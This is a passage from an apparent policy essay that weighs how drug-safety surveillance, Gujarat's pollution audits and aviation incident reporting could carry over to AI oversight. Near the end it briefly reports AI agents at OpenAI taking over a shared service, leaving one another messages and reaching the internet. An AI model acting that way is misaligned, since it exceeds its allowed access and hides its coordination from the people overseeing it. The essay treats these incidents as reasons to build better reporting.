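A pill keeps the same ingredients for decades, so ten years of records cover one product. But Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 within three months. Most of Sentinel's partners update their data every three to twelve months, so a copy of Sentinel for AI might produce its first results on a model that hardly anyone still used. That matters less for harms that appear quickly. The FDA wanted at least 25,000 new users before running its pilot searches, and a popular chatbot could probably reach that number in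 a day. For a harm that takes years to develop, researchers would have to study a series of models and might never learn which one caused it.

Rechecking a tester's work also requires that the product stay the same. In Gujarat, the engineers typically returned about ten days after the auditor. An AI company would have to keep an exact copy of the tested model, with the same safeguards and instructions, so that a second tester could repeat the test. Keeping that copy would cost little compared with building the model, and a testing agreement could require it.

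Sentinel's greatest advantage is that an insurer's records show both who took a drug and who later fell ill. The government also had a large share of the data from the start of each analysis, because its Medicare programme covers most older Americans. For AI, the developer knows who used the chatbot and the hospital knows who fell ill, but usually nobody can connect the two sets of records. Sending programs to the data would protect privacy in both cases, but it wouldn't connect the records. A government could come closest to doing so where it runs or pays for a service itself, for example by having public hospitals record which AI system drafted each note.

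The Gujarat reform depends on agreed measures more than the other examples do. It worked because two people with the same equipment should get roughly the same reading. Hacking tests come close to that, since a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. A central fund that assigned testers at random and paid a second team to repeat some of their work could therefore make reports on hacking more trustworthy. It would do much less for reports on flattery or bad advice, where even NIST's trained reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a failure. If two testers disagreed about a matter of judgement, there would be no clear basis for deciding which of them to pay less.

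Legal power supports all three older systems, including the parts that look voluntary. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. The FDA can order a company to do a study if it can't be done through Sentinel. Immunity is valuable to pilots only because the FAA could otherwise punish them. By contrast, an AI developer that gets a bad report from a voluntary tester is free to fix the problem, dispute the report or stop sharing its models.

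The proposal for NIST to run a national incident database copies half of the aviation system. NIST, like NASA, doesn't punish anyone, but aviation also has a regulation that limits the FAA's use of reports to punish people. For AI, Congress would have to set similar limits for every agency that might punish the person who reports. Aviation also protects individuals, while most proposals for AI concentrate on companies. Some of OpenAI's staff saw agents take over a shared service days before the attack on Hugging Face. A confidential channel would have let them report it outside the company. A rule like aviation's would have made reporting safe for them, although it would not have covered the break-in itself if that counted as a crime.

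The small number of AI developers makes anonymity harder. NASA can remove an airline's name from a report about a faded runway line, and any of thousands of crews might have written it. If a report describes a thousand agents sharing a message board, people in the field will guess the company at once. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would also be less effective. Gujarat had 34 to 42 auditing firms and hundreds of factories, so no factory mattered much to an auditor's future. With five developers, an evaluator would expect to work with each of them again soon. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where testers need time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI, but it would give the two sides more time to become friendly.

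Warning other companies about near misses is the easiest practice to transfer. It doesn't require a stable product, a count of uses or a legal definition of harm, and a handful of developers can reach one another quickly. By late May 2026, OpenAI's staff had noticed that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. If OpenAI had shared this then, AISI would have had two months to look for the same behaviour before its own accident in July.
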